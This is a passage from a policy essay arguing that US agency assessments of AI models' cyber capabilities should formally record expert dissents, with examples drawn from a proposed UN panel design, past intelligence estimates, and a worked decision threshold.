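Only one of these proposals explicitly provides for dissent, and it was written for an international body. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from Oxford, suggested that 15 to 20 independent experts write a yearly report and a council of 40 member states approve it. Any single state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds vote, or 27 states if all 40 voted.

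Participants could therefore publish a disagreement easily but would struggle to weaken the main text. That would be good for any joint assessment. Ordinary coordination in Washington works in nearly the opposite way, since agreeing on vague wording often takes less effort than adding a dissenting footnote.

Governments would hold this right, though, and the scientists could not add footnotes of their own. The scientists' committee would adopt the report by consensus and try to include "all credible positions". A minister might read that some experts expect a capability within two years, but not learn how many experts or which ones. The footnotes would show which governments objected, but governments can object for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council that could add a footnote only if its members agreed unanimously. That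 requirement would probably exclude most of the interesting disagreements.

(The United Nations set up its panel in August 2025 on a different plan, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and no council of states above them.)

An American version should let the people who did the technical work record their dissent in a footnote. If the NSA, CAISI and CISA assessed a model together, a member from each could have the right to add a footnote, while the NSA's director kept the final decision.

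### Models change faster than agencies can coordinate

Critics could reasonably object that an assessment will be out of date before the agencies finish debating it. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task a model can handle grows by about 16 per cent during a 30-day review (2^(1/4.7) = 1.16). If coordination took six months, that length would grow to about 2.4 times its starting value, and the agencies would be debating a model that was no longer current.

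This is a good argument against long coordination, but recording a dissent takes less time than resolving one. Morse and colleagues chose footnotes and majority votes partly to keep politics from delaying a yearly report. In a 30-day review, testers could work until day 20. The panel could give private estimates and discuss them over the next two days. Dissenters could then have until day 25 to write a paragraph each, so the panel would not have to agree on wording.

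Assessing abilities, and not just named models, would also help. If the NSA and CAISI disagree about what an attacker could do with any model that takes over a certain test network, their disagreement still matters when the next version comes out. Sacks expected the framework to apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability, so the panel should not have to meet for every minor update.

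Some decisions will have to be made too quickly even for this. An official who must decide by the evening whether to impose export controls could still ask each agency for one probability and one reason, and keep a record of the answers.

### Too few experts, and evidence in private hands

Most agencies have hardly anyone who can judge a test of an advanced model. The America First Policy Institute puts the top of the federal pay scale at about $250,000, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. Agreement from five agencies without AI engineers would add almost nothing to the NSA's assessment, and their dissents might add only noise.

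Assessments of AI should draw on the few people who have the expertise, but the law does not require their dissent to be recorded. An NIE must include the alternative views of "elements of the intelligence community", and CAISI, which has the government's best AI testers, is not one. In 2002 the Energy Department's centrifuge experts could dissent through their department's intelligence office, but CAISI's testers have no such office. The National Intelligence Council could still invite them onto a panel and print their disagreement under their own name without any change in the law.

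If a covered model appeared every month and each panel took two people the whole month, the panels would occupy two of CAISI's 20 to 30 employees all year. That is a lot for a small office, but leaving out the panels would be an odd way to save staff time. An agency without experts could still say openly whose technical judgement it was relying on, as the State Department did in 2002.

The companies hold much of the evidence, because they know how they trained a model, what their own tests found and how the model behaved when something went wrong. Access under the order is voluntary and comes with conditions on confidentiality and use. A company could give the NSA more than it gives CAISI, and the two might then disagree only because they had seen different evidence.

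A dissent entry can show how much an estimate depends on information the company has not released. CAISI's member might write that the estimate would fall from 50 to 20 per cent if the company released its logs of failed attacks. The government would then know what to ask for, and the company would have a reason to provide it. Readers would also know if the company refused, though a refusal proves little because the company may be protecting trade secrets.

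Companies might share less information if they expected critical dissents to leak. Staff exchanges could discourage dissent. Analysts who have spent 90 days at a company would understand its models better, but some may hope to work there later, which would put them in a position like that of the CIA officers on loan to the National Intelligence Council in 2020. A panel should therefore disclose its members' recent and planned work for the developer.

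### Secret dissents

If the whole assessment is classified, a dissent in it does not help the public, the developer or the companies that depend on the model. De Mooy points out that Anthropic's customers lost access to its models for 19 days without any published criteria for the decision.

A secret dissent can still be useful, because the main readers of an intelligence assessment have always been officials with clearances. The dissents on Soviet missiles were secret, and they contributed to a search for better evidence. But people without clearances have more at stake in assessments of AI than they had in the missile assessments of 1960, because they own the AI systems being assessed or use them to run hospitals and banks.

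De Mooy notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret assessment methods, and argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. A short public notice based on the same principle could be a compromise. It might disclose, without describing any attack, that three agencies assessed a model, and that two judged it likely to help a novice break into a hardened network while one judged this unlikely. The full dissent would go to the congressional intelligence committees, which could check that the notice was fair.

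Sometimes even the count of dissents would reveal too much. If only one agency had a certain source, its lone dissent could point to that source. The notice could then give the range of estimates without names. The government should avoid repeating the mistake of the 2002 white paper on Iraq, which described the centrifuge experts' objection only as the doubts of "some" specialists.

### Excuses for inaction or alarm

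When analysts disagree about whether a model is safe, officials can quote whichever one supports what they want to do, whether that is nothing or restricting a company. The temptation is strong with AI because a delay costs the developer money and a mistake could do much greater harm to other people.

An official can limit this by deciding in advance what probability would justify acting. Suppose a month's delay costs 5 units and would prevent half of a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above

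> 5 / (0.5 × 100) = 10 per cent

If most of the panel puts the danger at 60 per cent and a dissenter puts it at 25, every member's estimate is above the 10 per cent threshold for delay. An official who cites the dissent as a reason to release the model has misused it, and anyone with the assessment can show why. If the majority puts the danger at 4 per cent and the dissenter puts it at 15, the dissent could change the decision only if an official gives the dissenter's figure more than about 55 per cent of the weight (4 + 0.55 × 11 ≈ 10), and the official should have to explain that choice.

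The numbers will be rough, and officials will argue about the costs as well. But an official looking for an excuse could also find one in a vague consensus, and if an unrecorded doubt leaks from an agency, the public will probably hear it without the majority's reply.
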